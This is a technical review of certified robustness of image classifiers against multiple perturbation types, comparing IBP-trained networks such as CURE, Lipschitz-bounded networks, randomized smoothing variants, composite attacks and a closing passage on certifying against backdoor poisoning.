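Jiang and colleagues call CURE the first multi-norm certified training framework. Other researchers had already used randomized smoothing for several norms. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), for example, combines ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates from two kinds of noise. But those certificates are probabilistic, so CURE might still be the first deterministic method.

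MMR-Universal is a counterexample there too, because its union certificates are deterministic. Croce and Hein also described it as the first method with such guarantees. A narrower claim, that CURE was the first to do this with IBP-based training, is easier to defend. In 2019, Croce and Hein wrote that it was unclear whether IBP training could be extended to norms other than ℓ∞.

CURE certifies far more images than MMR-Universal on MNIST, where the two can be compared. For most datasets, their radii differ in ways that prevent a comparison. On CIFAR-10, for example, MMR-Universal's ℓ1 radius of 2 is four times that of CURE's smaller setting, but its ℓ2 radius of 0.1 is less than half as large. On MNIST, one of CURE's settings has the same ℓ1 radius (1) and ℓ∞ radius (0.1) as MMR-Universal, and an ℓ2 radius larger than MMR-Universal's 0.3. CURE's perturbation set therefore contains MMR-Universal's,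 so every certificate for the former is also valid for the latter. CURE certified 97.5% of the images for its union, and MMR-Universal certified 79.2% for its own.

Little of this improvement comes from training for several norms. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the network trained only for ℓ∞ already reached 94.9% for the union on MNIST. CURE itself added 2.6 points, and the other 15.7 came from everything else that changed between 2019 and 2024, including SABR, larger networks and better verifiers. So the 32.0-point MNIST gain in CURE's abstract must come from a setting with larger radii.

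Croce and Hein found no union certificates for their ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks and concluded that provable robustness in one norm brings no guarantee in another. With a newer ℓ∞-trained network and a newer verifier, 94.9% of the images have certificates for all three norms. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from how those particular networks and verifiers worked together, not from the ℓ∞ norm as a training target. At the larger CIFAR-10 radii, though, the conclusion still holds for current methods.

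### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to get deterministic certificates is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A network f has Lipschitz constant K in the ℓp norm if changing the input by δ changes the output by at most K‖δ‖_p in the same norm. If the correct class leads by a margin m, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* gives a general theorem for computing a certified radius from K and m.

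 The derivation in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, rests on Hölder's inequality. The lead over another class is a difference of two outputs, and an output change of size s in the ℓp norm can reduce that difference by at most 2^(1/q) · s, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The answer is therefore constant within the ℓp radius

m / (2^(1/q) · K).

For p = 2 this is m/(√2K), the formula that *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses for its ℓ2 certificates. If K is known in advance, computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks. Networks trained with SABR or CURE instead need a slow verifier for every image.

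As of late 2026, there appear to be no published results for a Lipschitz-bounded network on a union of norm balls, although in principle one could bound K separately for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and get three certificates for the same network. Designers usually build the network for one norm. SortNet, for example, has ℓ∞ robustness built into its architecture. It certified 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than SABR's 35.1%, but Müller and colleagues note that it can provide robustness against only one perturbation type at a time.

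Converting a certificate to another norm doesn't help much. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) calculates that an ℓ1 radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.072. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

It is hard to build one network that is tight in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Many ℓ2 designs use orthogonal layers, which preserve ℓ2 distances, so that the margin doesn't shrink from layer to layer. In an orthogonal matrix, the squares of the weights in each row add up to 1. To avoid stretching ℓ∞ distances as well, the absolute values of the weights in each row must add up to at most 1. Both conditions hold only if each row has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer can reorder its inputs and flip their signs, but it can't combine them. An orthogonal layer that mixes 64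 inputs with equal weights of ±1/8 can stretch ℓ∞ distances by a factor of 8.

A network can still have moderate constants in several norms if its layers shrink some distances, but this also makes its margins smaller. It is an open question whether training could find a good compromise. CURE avoids this problem because it trains only for good bounds around each training image and doesn't limit how the network behaves far from the data.

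## Randomized smoothing for several norms

Randomized smoothing doesn't constrain a network's layers, so it avoids the conflict that makes it hard to build a Lipschitz-bounded network for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its certificates depend on the noise distribution, and a distribution that gives large radii in one norm can give tiny ones in another. Smoothing a network with each of two distributions produces two different classifiers.

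### How the noise determines the norm

Suppose the noise shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount, uniform between −b and b. The noisy copies of an image then fill a cube with sides of length 2b. If an attacker changes pixel i by δᵢ, the cube moves, and the old and new cubes share a fraction

(1 − |δ₁|/2b) · … · (1 − |δ_d|/2b)

of their volume. Votes can change only outside the overlap, and the part outside is at most ‖δ‖₁/2b. A label with a share p of the votes therefore keeps its majority as long as

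‖δ‖₁ < 2b(p − 1/2).

The bound adds up the changes to the pixels, so uniform noise gives ℓ1 certificates.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, studied which shape of noise is best for each norm. When noise fills a shape evenly, moving the shape slightly reduces its overlap with the original by the length of the move times the area of the shadow the shape casts in that direction. The best shape casts small shadows in the directions where the attacker can go furthest. An ℓ1 attacker goes furthest by changing a single pixel, which favours a cube because its smallest shadows are along the pixel axes. An ℓ2 attacker can go equally far in every direction, which favours a sphere, and Gaussian noise has spherical symmetry. For ℓ∞, the best shape is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from, but a sphere approximates it to within a constant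 factor.

The theorem behind this concerns images whose winning label barely has a majority. When the vote is clearer, the ranking can change. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, list the radius formulas: against ℓ1, Gaussian noise gives σΦ⁻¹(p) and Laplace noise of scale s gives −s·log(2(1 − p)). With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case, the ℓ1 radii are:

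| Share p of the winning label | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.38 |

Uniform noise gives the largest certified radius in close votes and the smallest in nearly unanimous ones, because its radius can never exceed b. But p also depends on the noise, and networks classify more accurately under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, using the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero. At a standard deviation of 0.25, Gaussian noise had the larger average ℓ1 radius, 0.430 against 0.331, but clean accuracy was only 76.4%, against 86.4% with uniform noise. When they raised the standard deviation of the uniform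 noise to 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 75.2% and the average radius rose to 0.967, more than twice the Gaussian figure. Yang and colleagues also got better results with uniform noise, which reached 43% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 2 on CIFAR-10, against 16% with Laplace noise.

### The dimension penalty for ℓ∞

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. By the norm inequalities, the ℓ1 radius is also 1.16, but the ℓ∞ radius is only 1.16/√3072 = 0.021, or 5.4/255. Uniform noise of the same strength certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.0004, or 0.1/255, because the radius shrinks by roughly a factor of d instead of √d.

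A better conversion would not help, because the limit comes from the noise itself. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise mostly cancels out and changes the total by about σ√d, while an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the same direction changes it by εd. The attacker can therefore change the prediction once ε is of the order of σ/√d, whatever the distribution of the independent noise. Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for every smoothing method that uses only the label probabilities, even if the noise varies from image to image.

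According to *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020), certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius requires noise whose standard deviation σ grows like √d in at least 99% of the pixels, where d is the number of values in the image. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote certifies an ℓ2 radius of no more than 3.8σ. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would make the image unrecognizable.

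Using more information about the network could avoid the limit. Yang and colleagues mention one method that computes further statistics of the base classifier, but it is 100 times slower.

### Combining Gaussian and uniform certificates

Since Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 and uniform noise suits ℓ1, Nandi and colleagues use both on the same base network. For each image they run the sampling procedure once with each noise. Each run returns a label with an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 radius, or abstains if it cannot confirm a majority. A hybrid classifier then combines the two runs:

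| Outcome of the two runs | Hybrid label | Certified radii |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | That label | The larger of the two radii in each norm |
| One run abstains | The other run's label | The other run's radii |
| Different labels | Abstain | Zero |
| Both abstain | Abstain | Zero |

In practice, Gaussian noise gives the larger ℓ2 radius, because the average ℓ2 radius from uniform noise was only 0.005 to 0.01. Either type of noise can give the larger ℓ1 radius.

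These rules do not give a valid certificate for the hybrid. Suppose both runs label an image "cat", and the Gaussian run, with σ = 0.5, certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.8. An attacker then makes a change of ℓ2 size 0.799. The Gaussian-smoothed classifier's top class is still "cat", as its certificate guarantees, but perhaps with only 50.1% of the votes. Sampling cannot confirm such a small majority, so the run abstains. The uniform-smoothed classifier has no certificate at that distance and may return "dog" without abstaining. The hybrid then returns "dog" inside the radius certified for "cat". The cascades that Mangal and colleagues attacked fail for the same reason.

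Under a stricter rule, the hybrid would abstain whenever either run does. Barring sampling errors, the Gaussian run returns "cat" or abstains inside the certified ball, so the hybrid could never return another label there. An attacker could still force it to abstain, and it would abstain more often on clean images. The published radii are best read as the weaker claim that, for every perturbation within them, at least one of the two smoothed classifiers still gives the original label the highest probability.

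### Training noise and average radii

The base network has to do well under both types of noise. Nandi and colleagues train it on the sum of a Gaussian and a uniform variable, where the uniform variable's standard deviation is 0.87 times the Gaussian's. They expect this to make training more stable because the sum has thinner tails than a Gaussian. In a test with Gaussian noise of 0.5 at certification, training on the sum gave an average ℓ2 radius of 0.560 and clean accuracy of 61.3%, compared with 0.526 and 56.9% for Gaussian training noise of the same total strength.

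They also add a regularizer to the loss,

β · [KL(f(x + NU) ‖ f(x + N)) + KL(f(x + NU) ‖ f(x + U))],

where N is Gaussian noise, U is uniform noise, NU is the mixed training noise and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It pulls the network's predictions under the three noises together, which should also make the two runs disagree less often. It matters more than the shape of the noise: in one comparison it raised the average ℓ2 radius from 0.570 to 0.742 and lowered clean accuracy from 61.8% to 59.3%.

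Nandi and colleagues compared methods at matched clean accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The strongest baseline uses Gaussian noise with consistency regularization, an earlier method that penalizes predictions that vary between noisy copies of an image. This baseline's ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are equal.

| Clean accuracy | Baseline, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | Hybrid, ℓ1 | Hybrid, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 45% | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.769 |
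| About 60% | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| About 65% | 0.707 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| About 71% | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| About 74% | 0.545 | 0.577 | 0.556 |

The hybrid's ℓ1 radii are 3% to 8% larger than the baseline's. Its ℓ2 radii are nearly the same, and slightly smaller at 71%. An ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, and the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are so close that the certified union is little more than the ℓ2 ball with short spikes along the pixel axes.

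Uniform noise alone had reached an average ℓ1 radius of 0.967 at 75% clean accuracy. The hybrid reaches 0.577 at about the same accuracy, because its network must also work under Gaussian noise and tolerates much less uniform noise. Covering ℓ2 therefore reduces the ℓ1 radius by about 40%, even before correcting the rule for combining the runs.

### UniCR

*UniCR* replaces the formulas with a numerical search, which works for any continuous noise density and any ℓp norm. It uses the same worst-case argument as Gaussian smoothing. For a given change δ, some noisy images become less likely when the noise cloud moves by δ. The most fragile classifier gives the winning label to the images whose likelihood drops the most, up to a total share p. If its share after the move is exactly one half, δ lies on what the paper calls the robustness boundary. The certified radius is the smallest ℓp size of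 any δ on this boundary. UniCR looks for it in four steps:

1. Choose a direction for δ.
2. Draw samples of the noise and find the likelihood ratio below which a share p of them falls.
3. Estimate the worst-case share after the move, and adjust the length of δ by binary search until the share is one half.
4. Change the direction so that the boundary point comes closer to the image, and repeat.

The last step uses particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate directions moves towards the best ones found so far. The search starts from a change to one pixel or, for ℓ∞, an equal change to every pixel. It takes less than ten seconds per image.

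The weak point is the search over directions. The radius is a minimum over all directions, so if the search misses the worst one, the computed radius is too large and the supposed certificate covers perturbations that can change the answer. Bounds such as IBP can only underestimate robustness, but this search can overestimate it, as an attack does when it fails to find an adversarial example. *UniCR* acknowledges in an appendix that the method may not always strictly satisfy certified robustness. The computed radii do closely match the exact ones known from theory, including those for Gaussian noise against ℓ2 and Laplace noise against ℓ1. Six attacks at exactly the computed radius also never changed an answer on CIFAR-10. The attack result is weak evidence, however, because real networks are usually less fragile than the worst case that a certificate must cover.

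The search makes it easy to compare noise shapes. The paper tries densities proportional to exp(−|x/α|^β) on MNIST, where β = 1 is Laplace noise and β = 2 is Gaussian. It scores each by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius:

| β | ℓ1 score | ℓ2 score | ℓ∞ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.84 | 1.04 | 0.042 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 2.74 | 1.60 | 0.064 |
| 1.5 | 2.43 | 2.09 | 0.084 |
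| 2 (Gaussian) | 2.26 | 2.20 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 0.069 |

Each row uses one kind of noise for all three norms, so none is a hybrid. Switching from Gaussian noise to the best noise for ℓ1 raises the ℓ1 score by 25% and halves the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores. Heavy-tailed noise does well against ℓ1 here because votes on MNIST are nearly unanimous, the case in which Laplace noise also did best above. The paper also concludes that Gaussian noise (β = 2) is not optimal for ℓ2, because it scores 2.198 and β = 2.25 scores 2.208, but a difference of half a percent on 1,000 images is weak evidence for that.

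UniCR can also tune the noise separately for each image. With 4,000 noisy copies per image, this raised certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images from 39.2% to 45.8% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, from 38.6% to 48.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 43.6% to 53.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. But the certified radius holds only if the classifier keeps using the noise chosen for the original image. A deployed system would instead tune its noise to the attacked image it receives. UniCR acknowledges in its appendix that certification may be inaccurate if the input has already been perturbed.

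### Joint confidence

When a union certificate combines runs with several noises, its probability of error is at most the sum of theirs. If each run is wrong with probability α = 0.1%, a certificate that uses three noises is wrong with probability at most 0.3% per image. Among 10,000 images, we would therefore expect up to 30 wrong certificates, compared with 10 for a single noise.

Setting α to 0.033% for each run restores the total to 0.1% and barely reduces the radius when there are many samples. With 100,000 samples and a unanimous vote, the Gaussian radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.78σ. With only 200 samples it falls from 1.83σ to 1.76σ, but having so few samples reduces the radius much more than the correction does.

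Nothing adds up when several radii follow from one estimate. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier all rest on the same lower bound for p, so all three hold together with 99.9% confidence. The more general formula in *Position* does need two bounds at once, because it replaces σΦ⁻¹(p) with

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)),

where p′ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The extra bound can be worth having. If the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the radius is 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ.

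UniCR estimates more quantities, and its appendix gives a lower bound on the confidence of (1 − α)²(1 − 2e^(−2nΔ²))⁴ for n noise samples and an estimation error of Δ. With n = 1,000, Δ = 0.1 and α = 0.1%, the bound is 99.8%. However, with an error of 0.1, a worst-case share of 0.4 could be estimated as 0.5. For an error of 0.01, the bound is only about 0.01% even with 4,000 samples, and about 38,000 would be needed to bring each factor to 99.9%. Drawing more samples is feasible because they do not require running the network. If one also tunes the noise by estimating p for ten candidates and keeping the best result, the chance of error can be ten times as large.

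### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of the sampling. Their method runs the network once, approximates it near the image with a linear function, and uses this to predict the effect of the noise. It then fits a simple distribution over class probabilities to that prediction and samples from the distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. They tested the method under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, they report 81.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29.2% for ordinary smoothing. In their ℓ2 tests, certifying an image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8.

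These figures are not certificates for the smoothed network, because the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, not the error of the fit. The ℓ2 results suggest that the fitting error is very large. With σ = 0.5 and a network trained without noise, direct sampling gave 8.4% accuracy at radius zero, but the approximation gave 85.4%. Direct sampling estimates the smoothed classifier itself, so the approximation evidently does not describe that classifier. Lin and colleagues bound the error of one step in theory, but only for small variations in the class scores, and their derivation assumes Gaussian noise.

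Losing a factor of √d matters much less when the attacker controls few input features. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, studies language models that classify network traffic from a list of measured features. An attacker can directly set 14 to 27 of these, such as packet sizes and port numbers, so Li adds Gaussian noise to those features only. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ budget of ε on k features when R ≥ ε√k. For ε = 0.05, this requires a radius of 0.19 with 14 features and 0.25 with 25. On two datasets, 55% to 100% of the test inputs met this condition, and the median radius was 1.8 to 5 times the required radius.

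For these inputs the ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball. Li nevertheless warns against reading the result as a full ℓ∞ certificate, and the attacks in question also use budgets of 0.15 and 0.30. Each certificate used only 200 noisy copies of the input, because every copy requires a run of a language model. At σ = 0.25 this limits the ℓ2 radius to 0.46, but a budget of 0.15 on 14 features needs 0.56. With 100,000 copies the limit would be 0.95, enough for a budget of 0.15 on all three datasets but not for 0.30. Results also depended heavily on training with noise. On the third dataset, certified accuracy was at most 24% until Li added more noisy training copies, which raised it to 69% for one model and 76% for another.

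Noise can also be stronger on some input values than on others. Hong and colleagues show that if the noise on value i is σᵢ times as strong as in a standard scheme with radius R, the certificate covers every perturbation δ for which the vector of ratios δᵢ/σᵢ has an ℓp norm of at most R. The certified set is a stretched ball. It allows large changes to values that tolerate a lot of noise, but the largest ordinary ball inside it has radius only R times the smallest σᵢ.

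### Comparison with deterministic certificates

A single Gaussian certificate can cover a whole union if its ℓ2 ball contains the others, so smoothing can be compared directly with CURE. At CURE's larger CIFAR-10 radii (8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1), an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains all three balls. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing certified 5.6% of the images at that radius in *UniCR*'s tests, whereas CURE certified 29.3% for the union. At CURE's smaller radii, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 is enough, and smoothing certified 38.6% compared with CURE's 61.2%. Better training would help smoothing, but CURE, which is deterministic, is well ahead on small images when the union includes an ℓ∞ ball.

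Smoothing has the advantage on large images and large models. On ImageNet, Gaussian smoothing certified 34.2% of 500 photographs at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, and the same certificates cover ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii of 1.5. Jiang and colleagues' deterministic experiments went no further than TinyImageNet. Li's base classifiers have eight billion parameters, hundreds of times as many as the networks in the certified training benchmark. Cohen and colleagues point out that the base network only has to classify well under noise, and that its decision boundaries don't have to be analysed.

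A deterministic certificate has no sampling error. Verifying a network trained with CURE is slow, but the network then classifies each input in a single pass. A smoothed classifier needs many passes for every prediction, even when no certificate is needed. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples on a data-centre GPU. On a Raspberry Pi, a CIFAR-10 image took more than 11 minutes, even with a small network.

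## Why robustness to each attack does not cover attacks in combination

Certificates for a union assume that the attacker uses only one perturbation type on each image. An attacker who can add both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise has no reason to use only one. How much the attacker gains by combining them depends on the budget for each type and on the shape of the perturbation sets.

### Splitting one budget or spending two

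Tramèr and Boneh introduced an affine attacker, who splits a single budget between two perturbation types. For each input, this attacker picks a share β between 0 and 1, scales one perturbation set by β and the other by 1 − β, and adds a perturbation from each scaled set to the input. A stronger attacker uses both sets at full size, as in a composition.

| Attacker | Perturbation | Perturbation set for two norm balls |
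|---|---|---|
| Picks one type | r₁ or r₂ | The union |
| Splits one budget (affine) | βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂ | The convex hull of the union |
| Spends both budgets in full | r₁ + r₂ | The sum of the two sets |

Suppose a linear classifier has four inputs with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the radii are 1 for ℓ1 and 0.5 for ℓ∞. The best ℓ1 attack changes only the first input and lowers the score by 3. The best ℓ∞ attack lowers every input by 0.5, which also lowers the score by 0.5 × 6 = 3. An affine attacker, which uses a fraction β of the ℓ1 radius and 1 − β of the ℓ∞ radius, lowers it by 3β + 3(1 − β) = 3 for any split. Applying both attacks at full strength lowers it by 6. If the correct class leads by 4, the prediction stays correct under either attack alone or any split between them, but not under both at full strength.

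The sum of two balls fits inside their hull scaled by two, because r₁ + r₂ is twice the average of r₁ and r₂, which lies in the hull. For a linear classifier, certificates for both balls at doubled radii therefore cover the sum. For other classifiers, one can look for a single ball that contains the sum. At CURE's larger CIFAR-10 radii for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ (1.0 and 8/255), an ℓ2 ball of radius 2.02 contains every sum, and one of radius 1.74 contains the union. A Gaussian smoothing certificate would therefore need a radius only 16% larger to cover the sum than to cover the union.

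### What a split budget can gain

Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3 generalizes the example. For a linear classifier and any two ℓp balls, the error against the affine attacker equals the error against the union. This follows from the convex hull argument, which also holds for a network that is linear throughout both balls.

A nonlinear classifier can lose this protection. In a problem constructed by Tramèr and Boneh, a classifier can resist the union of ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 1.5η and ℓ1 perturbations of radius 3. An affine attacker can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius, which is exactly enough to move the mean of every weak feature to zero. The attacker can then use the remaining third for an ℓ1 change of 1, which moves the strong feature x₀ to zero as well. The input then contains no information about its class, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

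When one of the types is a rotation or translation, combining attacks can raise the error of even a linear classifier. Theorem 4 uses the setting of Theorem 2, where the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, with N > 2. If the classifier gives every feature a positive weight and x₀ the largest, its error is strictly higher against the affine attacker than against the union of ℓ∞ noise and moves.

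The proof constructs an input that only the affine attacker can defeat. Let A be the most that ℓ∞ noise can lower the score. The input has a score of 1.1A, and the most damaging move, swapping x₀ with the feature next to it, also lowers the score by A. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1A, so the classification does not change. But the swap needs only two of the N positions, so with N = 49 it uses 4% of the budget and leaves 96% for noise. Together, the swap and the noise lower the score to 1.1A − A − 0.96A = −0.86A.

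Scaling a norm ball by β also scales the damage by β, so an attacker who does more damage with one type does less with the other. Movement, by contrast, can do all its damage with a small part of the allowed amount, which leaves the attacker almost all of the allowed noise. The theorem proves that this happens for some inputs but gives no estimate of how many.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the effect on their networks trained with the "max" strategy:

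| Data and attacks | Accuracy against the union | Accuracy against the affine attacker | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 |

They conclude that blending ℓp perturbations is no stronger than letting the attacker choose one type for each image, as expected if networks are nearly linear close to the data. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, because on at least 31 of the 1000 test images the network withstood the separate ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks but failed under a blend. Either the network is not quite linear, or the separate attacks failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

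The losses with rotations may be underestimates. Tramèr and Boneh measured accuracy against the union by trying every rotation and translation on a grid. For the affine attack, they sampled rotations and translations at random, added ℓ∞ noise to each result and kept the worst result. They did not test an attacker who could use both budgets in full.

### Several image changes in sequence

Hsiung and colleagues did test full budgets. Their composite adversarial attack can change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it and add ℓ∞ noise, each within its own interval. Hue can take any value on the colour wheel, rotation goes up to 10° either way, brightness can change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the factors for saturation and contrast range from 0.7 to 1.3. The attack adjusts each operation's parameter in ten gradient steps before going on to the next.

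The table gives the share of initially correct CIFAR-10 images that each attack without ℓ∞ noise turned into errors, for three networks of the same architecture:

| Training | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast | Sum of the five | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.4% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 28.7% | 53.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 19.3% | 2.6% | 9.3% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 51.3% | 75.5% |
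| On combinations | 2.0% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 14.9% | 18.8% |

An attacker who picks one of the five attacks for each image can succeed on at most the sum of their individual success rates, and on fewer images if some fail under several attacks. The combined attack succeeded on 75.5% of images for the ℓ∞-trained network, so at least 24.2% withstood each attack alone but failed under the combination. For the ordinary network, the corresponding minimum is 24.9%. Some of these additional failures may occur because the combined attack also searches over the order of operations.

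The same calculation gives weaker results on ImageNet. The lower limit is 6.1% for the ordinary network, and there is none for the ℓ∞-trained network because hue changes alone fooled it on 39.9% of its images.

Training against ℓ∞ noise made the networks more vulnerable to these combinations. Accuracy under all five changes was 44.2% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 21.3% for the ℓ∞-trained one. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 20.6% and 9.0%. Once the attack also included ℓ∞ noise, the ordinary networks classified no images correctly.

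Accuracy fell with each operation that Hsiung and colleagues added on ImageNet:

| Operations in the attack | Ordinary training | Training on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| + brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| + contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| + ℓ∞ noise | 0.0% | 11.8% |

### The order of operations

Changing the order of two operations can change the result. Brightening a pixel of 0.5 by 0.2 and then multiplying it by a contrast factor of 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. When brightness comes first, the contrast factor also multiplies the shift, so the largest shift is 0.26 for a factor of 1.3 and 0.14 for a factor of 0.7. When contrast comes first, the largest shift is 0.2 for any factor. Each order can produce images that the other cannot, so a certificate for one order does not automatically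 cover the other.

Six operations have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every image. Hsiung and colleagues keep a table of weights for which operation goes in which position. They build a blended image by applying all the operations at every position, in proportion to their weights. They then raise the weights that increase the classifier's loss and read a new order from the table. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network was 31.5% accurate under random orders of the five image changes and 21.3% accurate under orders chosen this way.

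They also tested pairs of operations on ImageNet. Against the ℓ∞-trained network, changing the contrast and then adding noise succeeded on 58.2% of the images, and the reverse order on 48.8%. Changing the hue instead of the contrast gave 72.3% and 64.6%. For all five image changes, noise was more effective when it came last, probably because the attack can then fit the noise to the finished image. If noise comes first, the next operation alters it.

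Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how the attack searches. When Hsiung and colleagues optimized all the parameters at once instead of one after another, the success rate of the full attack on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.8% to 72.0%. Using only the joint search would have made the network look far more robust than it is. Certificates avoid this problem, and researchers have developed them for combined image transformations, using either pixel bounds or random sampling.

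Hsiung and colleagues argue that ℓp evaluations are incomplete because ten leading ℓ∞-robust networks ranked differently under composite attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks, with a correlation below 0.4 between the rankings. But the composite rankings for random and chosen attack orders had a correlation of only 0.16 with each other, so these ten networks may be too similar to rank reliably. The attacks' success rates are better evidence that ℓp evaluations are incomplete.

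### Training on combinations

Hsiung and colleagues' defence, generalized adversarial training (GAT), trains a network on composite examples. They start from an ℓ∞-robust network because training from scratch was unstable, and they apply all six operations to every training image, either in random order or in the order their attack sets.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | ℓ∞ training | GAT, random order | GAT, chosen order |
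|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.0% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| ℓ∞ noise alone | 49.2% | 38.7% | 41.9% |
| Five image changes combined | 21.3% | 66.0% | 66.6% |
| Five image changes and ℓ∞ noise | 3.7% | 18.8% | 21.8% |

GAT triples accuracy against the combined image changes but lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 7 to 11 points, another case where training for robustness to one type of perturbation reduces robustness to another. Choosing the order of attacks during training raises accuracy against the full attack by three points, but training then takes 28 hours instead of 16 on eight GPUs. Hsiung and colleagues used random orders for ImageNet to save time.

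Searching for harmful parameters during training matters more than the order of the attacks. An ℓ∞-robust network fine-tuned instead with ordinary adversarial training on images with random changes in hue, contrast and other properties had 9.8% accuracy against the full attack, compared with 21.9% for GAT on the same architecture.

Even with GAT, accuracy under the full combination is only about half of what it is under ℓ∞ noise alone. Researchers have also studied combinations less than unions. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 18 semantic attacks as well as ℓp noise, but leaves combined perturbations to future research.

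### Reporting a region instead of a radius

With several budgets, a single certified radius leaves out how they interact. In the linear example above, the correct class leads by 4, ℓ1 noise lowers the score by 3ε₁ and ℓ∞ noise by 6ε∞. The classifier withstands both in full whenever

3ε₁ + 6ε∞ < 4.

The separate radii are 4/3 for ℓ1 and 2/3 for ℓ∞, but an attack that combines both perturbations can succeed even when each is within its own radius. The pairs of budgets below both radii fill a rectangle, and the safe pairs fill only the triangle below its diagonal, which is half the area.

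Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, define such a region for attacks on training data. In a poisoning attack, someone alters part of the data from which a classifier learns. A backdoor attack also alters the test input. Their threat model has four budgets:

- the number of altered training examples, m
- the change to the features of each altered example, ε_f
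- the change to its label
- the change to the test input, ε_te

The robustness region is the set of all combinations of these budgets for which the prediction cannot change.

To certify a combination, Rose and Oprea train thousands of classifiers, each on a random sample of k training examples with added noise, and have them vote on a noisy copy of the test input. An attack changes the distribution of these randomized datasets. Rose and Oprea bound this change with f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ, and then check whether a change of that size could overturn the vote.

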